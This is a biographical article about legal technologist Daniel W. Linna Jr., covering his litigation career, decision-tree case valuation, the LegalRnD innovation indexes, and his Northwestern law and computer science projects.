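# Daniel W. Linna Jr.: from law firm partner to Northwestern law and computer science

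## Education, technology work and litigation at Honigman

Daniel W. Linna Jr. is an American lawyer who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern University, where he teaches in both the law school and the computer science department. He argues that lawyers should judge legal work by its results, whether a person or an AI system does it. In a February 2026 interview on *Pioneers and Pathfinders*, a podcast from the law firm Seyfarth, he said the profession mostly looks at inputs instead, such as where lawyers went to law school.

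Linna entered law school at about thirty, after three degrees and four years in information technology. He earned a bachelor's degree in communication from the University of Michigan in 1995 and another in political science from Michigan State University in 1997. From 1997 to 2000 he was IT manager for a holding company that owned F.P. Miller, an industrial equipment business. He then worked as a developer and consultant, building websites and job-costing systems (software that tracks the cost of each job), and finished a master's degree in public policy and administration at Michigan State in 2001. *Daniel Waino Linna Jr*, an entry in Avvo's online directory of lawyers, gives these dates.

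In his IT job, Linna mostly learned how a business ran. In *Dan Linna*, a 2018 ABA Journal profile, Rynkiewicz described him organizing databases at F.P. Miller and turning the logic of its processes into SQL, the standard language for working with databases. For instance, a hypothetical rule such as "reorder a part when fewer than ten remain" becomes a query that the database can run by itself. Linna also collected performance figures that managers could use to run the company. He later told Chisling (2017), in *#LegalTechLives with Daniel Linna, Director of LegalRnD*, that he had seen many technology projects fail in those years, some because they did not solve the customer's problem and others because nobody used them.

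At the time, Linna did not see how this job connected to his later career. He told Seyfarth that he began law school convinced that law was different from technology, because everyone told him so. He planned to litigate and was surprised to learn that some lawyers did anything else.

Linna graduated magna cum laude from the University of Michigan Law School in 2004. According to Pursglove's Legal News profile *Attorney teaches the science of negotiation and litigation*, from around the time of Detroit's bankruptcy, he also won the prize for best brief in the school's moot court competition and helped edit its technology law review. He then spent a year clerking for Judge James L. Ryan of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Michigan and three other states.

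### Practice in Detroit

In 2005 Linna joined Honigman Miller Schwartz and Cohn, a large Detroit firm, as a litigator. He represented General Motors and other companies in commercial, automotive and bankruptcy disputes. Pursglove's list of his results includes the dismissal of a supplier's multimillion-dollar claims against a carmaker, and a ruling that a vehicle hauler was liable to another. Some of the work was specific to a manufacturing region, such as the tooling-lien disputes Honigman mentioned, which concern a toolmaker's claim on molds and dies it has made but not been paid for.

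Linna also handled electronic discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant emails and files. Lawyers traditionally read these documents one by one. In technology-assisted review, which American courts began to accept in 2012, lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not, and software learns from the sample to find relevant documents among the rest. Linna told Pursglove that this method was already replacing human review. For a litigator with his background, it was probably the clearest example of software doing work that clients had paid lawyers to do.

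After two years in practice, Linna tried a case alone for the first time, in a six-day trial without a jury before bankruptcy judge Steven Rhodes. He told Pursglove that his side won and that two higher courts affirmed the decision. The case was almost certainly a dispute between Big Buck Brewery & Steakhouse, a bankrupt restaurant business, and its landlord, Michael Eyde. The judge, the length of the trial, the contract claim and both appeals match, and Pursglove separately credits Linna with defeating a landlord's claim over mold in a restaurant.

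The restaurant had agreed to leave the building "in a safe condition" when it took out its equipment. It removed its walk-in coolers and left in January 2007, and the landlord then found mold. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *In re Big Buck Brewery & Steakhouse, Inc.*, one of the landlord's attorneys had left a roof door open in winter, which apparently caused a pipe to freeze and burst, and the water stood in the walls and carpet. Rhodes read the clause as covering only hazards created by removing the equipment. He found that the landlord had not proved that the removal caused the mold or made it measurably worse.

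Rhodes still awarded the landlord $13,640 for other damage from the removal, compared with the $60,400 in repairs that the landlord had first demanded. The district court affirmed in January 2009, and the Sixth Circuit did the same in *Michael Eyde v. Big Buck Brewery & Steakhouse* (Gilman, 2010). "Prevailed" seems a fair word for this, but the result was an amount of money between an outright win and an outright loss, and the method Linna came to favor also treats lawsuits as having such outcomes.

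### A lawsuit as a set of probabilities

According to Pursglove, Linna's early assessments for clients facing lawsuits covered the strengths and weaknesses of the case, how it might play out, opportunities for early settlement, and a present value based on the projected chances of success. The usual tool for calculating such a value is a decision tree. Each fork in the tree is an uncertain event, each branch has a probability, and each path ends in an amount of money. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that outcome. Multiplying each amount by its chance and adding the results gives the expected value, the average result if the same case could be run many times.

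Linna explained the method to his Honigman colleagues in a talk that used a hypothetical class action as its main example. Rynkiewicz reported that Linna's tree followed the suit through a summary judgment motion, a verdict, and a low, medium or high award, with a percentage for each. Carl Herstein, the partner in charge of the firm's work on fees and cost-efficiency, called the talk his introduction to Linna's "budding interest in legal innovation."

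The idea was not new. According to *Understanding Litigation Risk*, the consultant Marc Victor pioneered it, and insurers and lawyers have used it for more than thirty years. Accounts differ on how widely it has spread. Biedermann and Koehler (2022) wrote in *Influence Diagrams for Complex Litigation* that decision aids had proved valuable in medicine and business but had not affected legal practice. *Expected Value of a Lawsuit*, an introduction for lawyers, says that sophisticated lawyers typically think this way, or must at least talk this way to clients. Herstein's remark fits a middle view, that specialists knew the method well but an ordinary litigation department still found it novel.

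In an example with invented numbers, a company is sued for damages. It has a 40% chance of winning on summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in real dispute. (Judges often deny motions for summary judgment, as Tucker (2013) did to Linna's side in *In re Whyco Finishing Technology, LLC*.) If the case goes to trial, the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning. A winning plaintiff receives $200,000, $500,000 or $1 million, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. The company spends $50,000 to reach summary judgment and another $150,000 if there is a trial.

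| Outcome | Chance | Award | Defense costs | Total cost to defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant wins on summary judgment | 40% | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Defendant wins at trial | 30% | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Plaintiff wins, low award | 7.5% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Plaintiff wins, medium award | 15% | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Plaintiff wins, high award | 7.5% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |

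The average award, if the plaintiff wins, is $550,000. The plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning (60% × 50%), so the expected award is $165,000. The expected defense costs are $50,000 plus 60% of $150,000, or $140,000. The total expected cost is $305,000.

A defendant that cares only about averages should therefore accept any settlement below $305,000 and refuse anything above it. A lawyer who looked only at the expected award would wrongly advise turning down an offer of $200,000. If the plaintiff agrees with these estimates and also expects to spend $140,000 on lawyers, its claim is worth $25,000 to it, so any settlement between $25,000 and $305,000 is better for both parties than litigation. Once the judge denies summary judgment, the first $50,000 has already been spent and the rest of the case has an expected cost of $425,000. The defendant should then accept an offer of $350,000, which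 would have been too high before the ruling.

The calculation depends on percentages that are guesses. Changing the chance of summary judgment from 40% to 20% raises the expected cost from $305,000 to $390,000, and few lawyers could say with confidence which percentage is right. *Understanding Litigation Risk* also notes that people are inconsistent and error-prone when they make such estimates. A critic writing for JAMS, a company that provides mediators and arbitrators, calls the method unreliable for valuing settlements. The critic argues that the formulas leave out the costs of litigating, the toll of long uncertainty, and damage to reputations and relationships, and that lawyers use them in ways that violate basic assumptions of probability theory.

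The complaint about costs applies only to a badly drawn tree, since legal fees can be included, as they are above. It is harder to put a dollar value on reputation. A carmaker that needs its supplier next year may have good reason to accept a settlement worse than the expected value of going to trial. Lawyers can also easily misapply probability theory. The 50% chance at trial has to be the plaintiff's chance in a case that has already survived summary judgment, and such cases are stronger on average than all cases filed. A lawyer who ignores this when estimating the chance at trial, then multiplies it by the chance of surviving summary judgment, will underestimate the plaintiff's overall chance of winning.

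Defenders of the method make a narrower claim for it. *Decision Tree Analysis* offers trees as a cure for settlement figures that do not follow from the lawyer's own odds ("garbage-out"), but not for bad odds going in ("garbage-in"). That seems right, and the cure is useful because few people can combine five outcomes correctly in their heads. Practitioners writing in Dispute Resolution Magazine (2015) added that the numbers, used with care, help clients explain a settlement to shareholders and superiors. This is a weaker argument, since a number can reassure people without being accurate. A firm could test its accuracy by keeping its forecasts and checking whether the motions it rated at 40% succeeded about four times in ten. Neither Rynkiewicz nor Pursglove reports that Linna or Honigman ran such a check, though Linna would ask others for this kind of test in his later work.

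The $305,000 average also doesn't account for attitudes to risk. No outcome in the table costs that amount. The defendant has a 70% chance of paying $200,000 or less and a 7.5% chance of paying $1.2 million. General Motors, with many lawsuits running at once, can treat the average as a reasonable guide because its good and bad results will partly cancel out. A small company that expects one such lawsuit in its lifetime could have to close if it owed $1.2 million, so it may sensibly pay well over $305,000 to remove that possibility. The tree shows such a client how large the risk is, if the lawyer hands over the whole table and not just the total.

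### Teaching while in practice

While still at Honigman, Linna taught part-time at two law schools. At the University of Michigan he taught negotiation, which determines where parties end up within a range like $25,000 to $305,000. Many students arrived believing good negotiators are born that way, and he told Pursglove he refuted this on the first day. At Michigan State he taught a litigation class with Daniel Martin Katz, a law school classmate who had co-founded the ReInvent Law laboratory there. Their students began with law and economics and decision theory, then learned to assess a case early, compute its expected value and advise a client on it. The class also covered project management, process improvement and the use of data. In-house lawyers came to explain what they wanted from outside firms, and at the end student teams competed in a mock pitch for a client's litigation business.

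Only part of that syllabus is law in the usual sense. Much of the rest concerns what Linna calls legal-service delivery, meaning how legal help is produced and reaches clients. In *Asked & Answered*, a 2015 interview, he told Pursglove that delivery had changed very little in 160 years and that most lawyers still worked in a "craft mode." The decision tree also concerns delivery, since it leaves contract law unchanged but gives the client a set of amounts and probabilities to question, instead of an opinion that the case is fairly strong.

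Honigman was calling Linna a partner by 2011 and elected him an equity partner in 2013, in December according to Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's *Daniel W. Linna Jr*. Many large American firms have two kinds of partner. Equity partners own a share of the firm and are paid from its profits, while non-equity partners have the title but receive mostly a salary. Linna's earlier partnership was presumably the non-equity kind. He left in August 2014, about eight months after becoming an equity partner, to teach full-time at Michigan State.

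## LegalRnD and the innovation index at Michigan State

Michigan State hired Linna as assistant dean for career development and professor of law in residence. He told Rynkiewicz that he made the move because he "saw the potential for improving access to legal services." He also thought too many law schools had little contact with practicing lawyers or even with the computer science and business departments on their own campuses. On his blog, *LegalTech Lever*, Linna called leaving Honigman "a very difficult decision." He ran the careers office for two years, then moved full-time to the research center he had started in the meantime.

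That center grew out of ReInvent Law, a teaching and research program on law, technology and entrepreneurship that Katz had founded with Renee Knake, another Michigan State law professor. Linna renamed it LegalRnD (for "research and development") and narrowed its purpose. Rynkiewicz wrote that Linna refocused the program on legal-service delivery and access. Linna credited his predecessors with starting "something great." In an interview with Sohn (2017), in *Law Schools Can, Should, And Must Teach Innovation*, he said LegalRnD had expanded their curriculum, added field projects and worked more closely with the legal industry. Knake left for the University of Houston in 2016, according to the American Law Institute's *Renee Knake Appointed to MSU Board of Trustees* (2019).

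Northwestern Law says Linna became director in February 2015, but the center did not open publicly until July. He told Pursglove that it aimed to research better ways to deliver legal services, train students in skills beyond legal doctrine, and work with courts, firms and legal aid groups to put improvements into practice. In MSUToday's *New center aims to improve practice of law through science* (2015), he argued that lawyers worked hard for clients but had never invested in research and development.

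### How many people go without legal help

Linna's case for the center began with the unmet need for legal services. In 2015 he told Pursglove that about 80% of poor Americans and more than half of the middle class lacked access to them. He also said the World Justice Project had ranked the United States 65th of 99 countries for the accessibility and affordability of civil justice, tied with Botswana, Pakistan and Uzbekistan. The university's launch announcement put the figure at three out of four people with low to moderate incomes. In November 2017 Linna told Sohn that about 80% of people in the United States lacked access to civil legal services.

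These figures are not all consistent. If 80% of the poor and about 50% of the middle class go without, the share for the whole population must be lower than 80%. The 2017 statement was probably a loose version of the earlier one, which Chisling had recorded from Linna two months before. Linna attributed the numbers to "studies" and "experts" without naming them. The need is very large in every version, but none of them measures how much of it cheaper or faster service would meet, since some people may not know that their problem has a legal remedy.

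### T-shaped lawyers

LegalRnD's teaching followed the idea of the "T-shaped" lawyer, which Linna credited to Amani Smathers, a 2013 Michigan State law graduate. The upright of the T is deep legal expertise, and the crossbar is a working knowledge of other disciplines, such as process improvement, project management, data analysis, technology and business. Galvin (2017), in *My LegalRnD Fellowship*, contrasted this with the "I-shaped" lawyer of the twentieth century, who had only the legal expertise.

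Courses in the first year included Quantitative Analysis for Lawyers, Entrepreneurial Lawyering, E-Discovery, a general class on delivering legal services, and the litigation class that Linna had taught with Katz. The State News' *New MSU research center aims to revitalize legal field* (2015) noted that none of these courses were compulsory for law students.

The classes depended heavily on outside partners. In Quantitative Analysis, students learned Excel and were introduced to the programming language Python, and one year the Illinois Lawyers Trust Fund gave them a large dataset on legal aid services to analyze. Linna told Chisling that students in the litigation class picked a legal process they had seen in an internship and worked with the organization that used it. They mapped each step, tried to improve the process, and only then automated it with a software company's platform.

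### Lean thinking before technology

The order of work in that class reflected Linna's firm view in 2015 that "lean thinking" was the place to focus first, though he told Pursglove, "I love technology." Lean thinking is a method of continuous improvement, drawn from Toyota's factories, for finding and removing steps with no value to the customer. A team maps a process as it really runs, asks whether the customer would miss each step, tries a change, measures the result and starts again.

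Evans (2018), in *Lean Lawyering*, described an exercise at a workshop that LegalRnD ran with public-interest lawyers from Florida. Walk-in clients at a legal aid office took an average of 58.2 minutes to be served, and small groups had to redesign the visit to take 30. Evans's group mapped the visit and asked why it took so long, then asked "why" of each answer, five levels down, until they reached a cause they could do something about. Evans did not report that any office achieved the 30-minute target.

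Linna put lean thinking before technology for two reasons. Technology is expensive and does not always work, while lean projects are cheap and, "properly implemented," will almost always produce some improvement. A team that has standardized a process and knows which parts clients value can also better choose software for it. His view came from his years in IT, when he had watched companies pay for systems that solved the wrong problem.

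The second reason is better, because a court that puts a confusing eviction form online still has a confusing form. The first is harder to test, because anyone can blame a lean project's failure on poor implementation, as they can with software. Lean thinking can also do only so much to improve access. If a leaner process cut a lawyer's fee for defending an eviction from $3,000 to $2,000, a tenant behind on rent probably still couldn't pay it, whereas a good self-help program could serve one more tenant at almost no extra cost. Linna seems to have seen this, since he told The State News that same summer that LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, was a good place to start.

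### Courts, a hotline and the careers office

LegalRnD first tried the method on landlord-tenant cases at Michigan's 55th District Court. Linna and Ken Grady, a former corporate general counsel who taught at the center, led civil clerks and law students through a kaizen, a short improvement project. They looked at the procedure from the perspective of a tenant or landlord without a lawyer and aimed to make it easier to get through.

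Linna and Jim Manley of Michigan State's business college led a second project at Elder Law of Michigan, a nonprofit. The Michigan Bar Foundation helped pay for both projects. To help more callers, the nonprofit and the university later applied lean analysis to a network of 22 organizations whose legal hotlines took over 50,000 calls a year, according to the Center for Elder Rights Advocacy's *LEAN Manufacturing Analysis Helps Senior Legal Hotline Network Serve More Clients* (2016).

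Linna and Manley also used the method on the law school's own careers office, with students, alumni and employers as the customers.

Linna described the aims and activities of these projects to Pursglove in 2015, when the work was new, but he and his partners do not appear to have published before-and-after results for any of them. Useful measures would not have been hard to define. The court could have counted how many tenants without lawyers filed an answer or came to their hearing, and the hotlines could have counted callers helped per hour of staff time. The careers office's results would have been harder to measure. The market for new lawyers was recovering in those years, so a rise in graduate employment would have meant little without a comparison to similar schools.

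Chief Judge Louise Alderson of the 54A District Court in Lansing later asked LegalRnD to help her set up a pilot program to divert cases from eviction, and to collect data on their outcomes. Galvin, who worked on the project with Linna and two students, wrote in November 2017 that it was still under way. LegalRnD seems to have published no results from this project either. That is a real gap for a center whose director wanted lawyers to judge work by what it produces, and it means his case for lean thinking rests mostly on its record in other industries.

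### Counting innovation at large firms

The center's best-known work was an index meant to measure innovation at other institutions. The idea came from James Sandman, president of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States. Law firms already competed over published rankings of revenue and profit. In his 2016 keynote at FutureLaw, a conference held by Stanford's legal informatics center, CodeX, Sandman suggested also ranking firms on their use of technology. He hoped that competition would lead them to adopt it faster and eventually help people who could not afford lawyers. When he repeated the suggestion in 2017, Linna realized that nobody had acted on it. "Right then," he later wrote, "I decided to tackle this project" (quoted in LawNext's *Newly Launched Index Tracks Innovation and Tech Adoption at Law Firms*, 2017).

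Linna and four assistants launched the Legal Services Innovation Index that August. It had two parts, which used quite different evidence.

The first was a catalog of actual examples. For each one, the team recorded the firm, the area of law, the tool or discipline behind it, and whether it was a product, a service or consulting. An expert system, software that asks a user questions and applies legal rules to the answers, would count as a product. The first version had more than 200 entries from over 100 firms, with more entries from British firms than American ones. Entries were most common in corporate due diligence, compliance and litigation documents, and criminal law was among the areas with the fewest.

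For the second part, the firm index, the team ran Google searches of the websites of about 260 of the largest American, Canadian and global firms. They counted pages with terms from ten categories:

- alternative fees
- project management
- process improvement
- knowledge management
- automation
- data analytics
- artificial intelligence
- legal operations
- proactive law
- blockchain

A search for knowledge management, for example, counted pages containing either "knowledge management" or "knowledge engineering." Blockchain produced the most hits per firm on average, followed by project management.

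British firms were ahead here too. Legal Futures' *Innovation index suggests “more top UK law firms than US firms embracing AI”* reported 2,068 hits for the UK and 672 for the United States. Artificial intelligence accounted for 759 of the British hits. These figures are more likely to be averages per firm than the totals Legal Futures called them, since individual firms ranged from fewer than ten hits to nearly 15,000.

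### What the word counts measured

Ron Friedmann, a consultant who kept his own list of innovations at large firms, admired the project but, in Prism Legal's *Intriguing New Legal Services Innovation Index*, called its firm index "a word count, albeit a rather sophisticated one." A word count can misrepresent how much a firm innovates. A hypothetical firm with 2,000 web pages and a menu on each one linking to its blockchain group could score 2,000, while a firm that had built a program to draft answers to eviction suits, and described it on a single page, would score one.

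In the ABA Journal's *Blockchain, project management, AI score among top legal innovations in prof's index*, Linna acknowledged that a practice group listed in a menu could produce false positives, and asked whether bigger firms were "just better at marketing." A firm's rank also depended a good deal on the counting method. Eversheds Sutherland, Davis Wright Tremaine and Littler Mendelson had the most hits. Davis Wright Tremaine had set up a blockchain team the year before. Mayer Brown, K&L Gates and DLA Piper led on a second measure, which looked for frequent use of several topics.

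He also warned Legal Futures against reading much into the British lead. The British firms in the sample came from a list of the world's 100 largest, while the American sample went down to the 200th firm in the country. He said he was not measuring what mattered most, a culture in which everyone at a firm works on solving problems for clients. But he thought the firms' clients were sophisticated enough to find out which claims were real.

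Another problem with the blockchain result is that lawyers can advise clients on blockchain contracts without changing how they deliver that advice. When Linna turned to law schools a few months later, he put courses on blockchain and law outside the category of legal-service delivery. By that standard, much of the largest category in the firm index was probably not about delivery.

William Henderson, a law professor, made the fullest defense of the index in Legal Evolution's *Legal Services Innovation Index* (2017). He wrote that Linna and his students had "moved the state of the art from zero to one," because conversations about legal innovation had previously lacked data. He thought the results were plausible to someone who knew the market, though he accepted that large firms had an advantage. His main argument was that people change their behavior when someone measures it, an effect that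 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder had documented in law school rankings. Henderson expected partners who saw their firm far behind to push for change or take their clients elsewhere.

The effect is real, but it encourages the right behavior only if the measure rewards that behavior. The easiest way for a firm to raise its word count is to write more web pages. The catalog was harder to inflate this way because a firm needed a specific product or service to be listed.

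Even genuine innovation at these firms might do little for people without lawyers. Henderson conceded that the link between technology at big firms and access for ordinary people was "attenuated at best." Linna, however, told Chisling that the tools and methods for legal aid, consumer and corporate work are much more alike than different. His argument is fairly convincing for document automation, which can produce a lease or an answer to an eviction suit. It is less convincing for the due diligence tools prominent in the catalog, which help lawyers review companies their clients want to buy.

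Bob Ambrogi, the journalist who runs LawNext, objected that large firms were not the main source of new technology, and that the index left out smaller firms, law schools and private companies. The catalog gives this some support, since Henderson listed six firms whose entries involved the same outside software company, Neota Logic.

### The law school index

In November 2017 Linna added a prototype index of law schools. It covered 38 of the more than 200 in the country, which he described to Sohn as the "usual suspects" from existing lists of innovative schools. To qualify, a school had to teach at least one of ten delivery disciplines:

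- running a law practice as a business
- managing projects
- improving processes
- leadership
- entrepreneurship and innovation
- computational law, which turns legal rules into code
- empirical research methods
- analyzing data
- basic technology skills
- using technology in legal work

The team listed courses on subjects such as cybersecurity law separately, as "law and [technology]." Linna valued those courses, but he did not want schools to present them as training in delivering legal help.

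Chicago-Kent and Michigan State scored highest. FindLaw suggested that Michigan State probably wanted a list on which it could rank highly, and pointed out that only these two schools taught all ten disciplines. Linna told Sohn that he had sought and received feedback on his method, and he asked readers not to treat the prototype as a ranking. FindLaw accepted that the website disclosed the index's weaknesses. Still, LegalRnD had been teaching several of the ten disciplines since 2015, so Michigan State was always going to do well. LawNext's *New Index Measures Law Schools Innovation Technology Programs* (2017) noted that the list relied mainly on what Linna's team already knew of the market.

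A list of courses shows that a school offers project management, but not whether its graduates run projects any better. Linna would later criticize the profession for relying on this kind of evidence, which measures inputs rather than results.

Schools reacted quickly, as Henderson had predicted firms would. Galvin quoted a headline that Michigan State "ranks number one," and Northwestern Law's *Where AI Meets the Law* announced that the school had "ranked in the Top 4." Kevin O'Keefe wrote on LexBlog that the two indexes were having an impact, "measured in talk, dialogue and pressure" on firms and schools to act. His judgment seems about right, given what anyone could show at the time.

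### Later versions

Linna called the 2017 release "Phase 1" and planned two more phases, in which he would survey clients and ask firms about their innovation and use of technology. The client surveys would have answered some of the objections, since clients can say whether a firm's work has improved, but they do not appear to have happened. A small part of the plan was an online form through which firms could submit entries to the catalog, and the catalog is the part that kept growing.

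| Catalog version | Entries | Main sources for additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, August 2017 | More than 200 | Published sources |
| 1.01, November 2017 | 222 | Submissions from firms |
| 1.02, begun autumn 2018 | 334 | Submissions, and one Google search per firm (two pages of results) |
| 1.03, January 2020 | 706 | Submissions, firms' websites, and two Google searches per firm (five pages of results each) |

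The number of entries in the law firm catalog more than doubled between versions 1.02 and 1.03, but this is weak evidence that firms had become more innovative. The team read ten pages of search results per firm instead of two, so it would have found more even in an unchanged market. In *112 Additions to the Catalog of Law Firm Innovations, v.1.02*, Linna called the selection "somewhat ad hoc" and cautioned readers about comparing versions. He described a more systematic search in *379 Innovations Added to Law Firm Innovation Catalog Version 1.03*, which seems to have been the last version. The law school index had reached 40 schools by 2018. Linna was working on an update after that, but the planned expansion to every American law school does not seem to have appeared.

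### After Linna

Linna announced in the November 2017 interview with Sohn that that academic year would be his last at Michigan State, and said LegalRnD was "well positioned for long-term success." He left in the summer of 2018 for a visiting post at Northwestern.

Carla Reyes, a law professor who works on blockchain, took over as director. In October 2018, a podcast host still introduced her using roughly the center's old name (Baylor Prelaw, *The Law and Technology*, 2018), but it became the Center for Law, Technology & Innovation before she left in 2020. Dennis Kennedy, who had worked with LegalRnD students on a project while at Mastercard, followed her as interim director. The announcement, *MSU Law's Center for Law, Technology & Innovation Under New Interim Leadership* (Kennedy, 2020), traced the center back through LegalRnD to ReInvent Law and listed a "LegalRnD Lab" as one of the center's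 three arms. Kennedy announced the end of his time as director in *My Next Chapter* (2025).

Michigan State University College of Law's *The Center for Law, Technology & Innovation* describes the center as the successor to LegalRnD, but the emphasis has changed. The center's four focus areas are new technologies and law, law practice technology, supply chains and platforms, and new legal careers. They do not include lean thinking, and the first is closer to what Linna had distinguished in 2017 as "law and [technology]."

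## Law and computer science at Northwestern, and the Stanford affiliation

Linna's visiting post at Northwestern began in July 2018. Northwestern Engineering's *Computer Science and Law Students Collaborate through Innovation Lab* (2019) announced that he would become director of law and technology initiatives that fall. He still has that job, with a joint appointment in the law and engineering schools that he began as a senior lecturer. The two schools jointly run the initiative, which covers research, student projects, workshops and executive education. LexBlog reported from a meeting with law firms that Linna and the computer scientist Kristian Hammond wanted partners who understood a problem and could give them data.

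A senior lecturer at Northwestern holds a teaching post outside the tenure system. According to Northwestern University's *NTE Faculty Info* (2014), the law school required three to five years of experience in practice, government or legal education, plus one to three years of excellent teaching. It also offered renewable or long-term contracts.

The law school's website now gives Linna's title as Professor of Instruction, although the biography below it still calls him a senior lecturer. Neither school seems to have announced the change. Seyfarth in February 2026 and Northwestern Pritzker School of Law (2026) in an article from around March both called him a senior lecturer, so the new title probably came later that year. The new title probably did not change his job, since under a Northwestern University policy for the engineering school, lecturers with enough education and experience move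 to the matching Professor of Instruction rank, which is also off the tenure track.

Linna is also affiliated faculty at Stanford's CodeX, which works on how computers can represent and apply legal rules, but he is not employed there. Stanford Law School's *Daniel Linna* lists him as a CodeX affiliate and a visiting professor at Northwestern, though the latter title is several years out of date. The affiliation predates his move to Chicago, since Stanford Law School already called him affiliated faculty when he spoke at its 2018 FutureLaw conference.

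His visible work there consists of talks and writing, including a talk at a Stanford conference on computational antitrust and a chapter on the quality of legal services in a handbook edited by Roland Vogl, CodeX's executive director. He does not appear to have led a research project at CodeX.

### The Innovation Lab

Linna and Hammond teach the Innovation Lab, a course in which law and computer science students build software for an outside partner. The partners have included law firms, company legal departments, legal aid groups and judges. In 2019 the course had 30 students in six teams, and they had to demonstrate a running prototype rather than present slides. By spring 2026 it had 45 students, 24 of them from the law school, in eight teams.

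In Northwestern Engineering's *Innovation Lab Demos Spotlight “Technology for Law”*, Linna said the course was about "technology for law," not the law of technology. He had made the same distinction in his 2017 index of law schools.

The teams use Scrum, a form of agile project management. They work in one-week "sprints," hold short stand-up meetings and track their tasks on a shared board. They also learn Toyota Kata, a routine for improving work through small experiments, which continues the lean thinking Linna taught at Michigan State. He told Seyfarth that he wants teams to test their ideas instead of debating at length who is right. For example, if two students disagree about whether tenants will read a long explanation, they can show it to five tenants.

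One project came from the law firm Orrick in 2020. The firm's appellate lawyers prepare for oral argument with question-and-answer flashcards drawn from the briefs, and making the cards by hand is slow. Five students built a tool that extracts the questions and answers from eight sections of a brief and produces the cards. The tool took an average of 20 minutes to process a 60-page brief, according to Kalantar and Linna (2020).

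This is a good result for a one-term course, but Kalantar and Linna did not report how long a lawyer takes to make the same cards, or how many of the tool's cards a lawyer would keep. If lawyers had to rewrite most of them, the tool might save no time. They also didn't say whether Orrick went on to use it.

The evidence of use is slightly better for Omnibuster, a tool for reading bills that run to hundreds of pages. A team built it for a partner called LexShift in 2022, and another added search, comments and a table of contents the next year. LexShift probably saw some value in the first version, since it came back for a second.

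Linna had left Honigman partly to improve access to legal services, and two of the seven projects in 2020 were for people without lawyers. One was a disguised phone app that helps victims of domestic violence seek orders of protection without alerting an abuser. The other was a guide to eviction court in Cook County, where, the students reported, 90% of tenants represent themselves while roughly 80% of landlords have adequate representation. Most of the other projects that year were for companies and their lawyers, including one for Honigman.

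In 2026 a team worked with Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, on a method for grading the legal reasoning of AI models. The method combined scoring rubrics, a second AI model as a judge, and limited review by human experts. Ana Carvalho, a law student on the team, told the law school that the hardest part was defining "good" in a testable way, because lawyers often disagree about what it means.

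### When settlement stops courts from learning

Linna has worked with computer scientists on a mathematical model of the courts. In a common law system, judges make law partly by deciding cases, and later courts follow their decisions. Hartline, Linna and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Learning Foundations for Common Law*, treated this process as a learning algorithm and asked whether it learns efficiently.

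In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) use a model to study whether the legal system as a whole eventually arrives at the rule that courts use to decide cases. The parties do not know this rule. They estimate it from past rulings, then either settle or go to court, depending on which has the higher expected value after legal costs.

An example with invented numbers shows how it can fail. A landlord claims $1,000 from a departing tenant for repainting. No court has ruled on whether tenants owe this, and both sides give the landlord a 50% chance. Going to court would cost each of them $300. The landlord expects to gain $200 from a trial and the tenant expects to lose $800, so both are better off settling at, say, $500.

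Now suppose a court would have ruled that tenants owe nothing. The tenant has overpaid by $500. Each later tenant also pays $500 because there is no ruling to point to. A single trial would cost the two sides $600 in total and correct the error for every later tenant, but no individual landlord and tenant have enough reason to pay for it themselves.

Hartline and colleagues concluded more generally that when going to court costs too much compared with its benefits, too few cases get there, and the cases that settle continue to have inaccurate outcomes. If someone compels people to bring their cases, or gives them an incentive to, the inaccuracy disappears over time. In the example, a fund that paid both sides' $600 and a little extra would be enough.

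The result shows a limit of the decision-tree method from Linna's years at Honigman, which counts only one client's costs and benefits and so leaves out a precedent's value to other people. That omission is reasonable for a lawyer with one client, but not for a legislature deciding how much to spend on courts.

It is less clear that real courts learn this way. The model has a single rule for the courts to reveal, whereas real judges disagree and sometimes change the rule. Who chooses the cases may also matter. In the model by Dutz and colleagues, a high court always applies its own rule, and an advocate picks which cases to bring before it. In one version, lower courts copy the high court's ruling in the most similar earlier case.

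For instance, the high court might penalize landlords who return a deposit more than 30 days late. It has already ruled for a landlord who was 5 days late. A tenants' group then brings a case against a landlord who was 31 days late, and wins. A lower court deciding a case about a landlord who was 20 days late will find the 31-day case closer and rule for the tenant, although the high court would have ruled for the landlord. Both precedents are correct, but the choice of cases has led the lower court to draw the line at 18 days instead of 30.

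Dutz and colleagues caution that their model is so simple that it may not apply to actual American courts, and the same caution applies to the earlier model. Still, the two papers together suggest that those running a program to pay for test cases should consider carefully who selects them.

### An empathetic chatbot for tenants

Linna also helped Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues test whether sympathetic wording makes people trust a chatbot's legal help more. *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, a 2024 paper they wrote together, describes the experiment. Rentervention, a free service for Chicago-area tenants, assisted them.

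The 277 participants came from Northwestern's pool for psychology studies. They read about a tenant in a dispute with a landlord over a deposit. About a third then used an empathetic chatbot, a third used a neutral chatbot with the same legal logic, and a third read a page of frequently asked questions (FAQs). The empathetic version replaced "the tenant" with "you," used phrases such as "Let us think this through," and told users it cared about them. Half the participants read a version of the story meant to make them angry, which described failed heating in a Chicago winter and used many capital letters.

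Afterward, the participants rated how far they trusted the help they had received. Higher scores mean more trust.

| Source of help | Average trust, no anger | Average trust, anger |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic chatbot | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| FAQ page | 16.3 | 16.8 |

Empathetic wording raised trust by two points among participants who read the calmer story, but it did not help with the angry ones. Brunswicker and colleagues concluded that anger reversed the effect, but their data support only the weaker claim that anger removed the benefit. If the wording made no difference to angry people, chance alone would still produce a gap as large as the one they found about 54% of the time.

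Angry participants trusted the FAQ page more than the empathetic chatbot, by a margin that was just statistically significant. This is the more interesting comparison for a tenant service because people who look up their rights against a landlord are often angry, so the group that responded well to sympathy may be less typical of its users.

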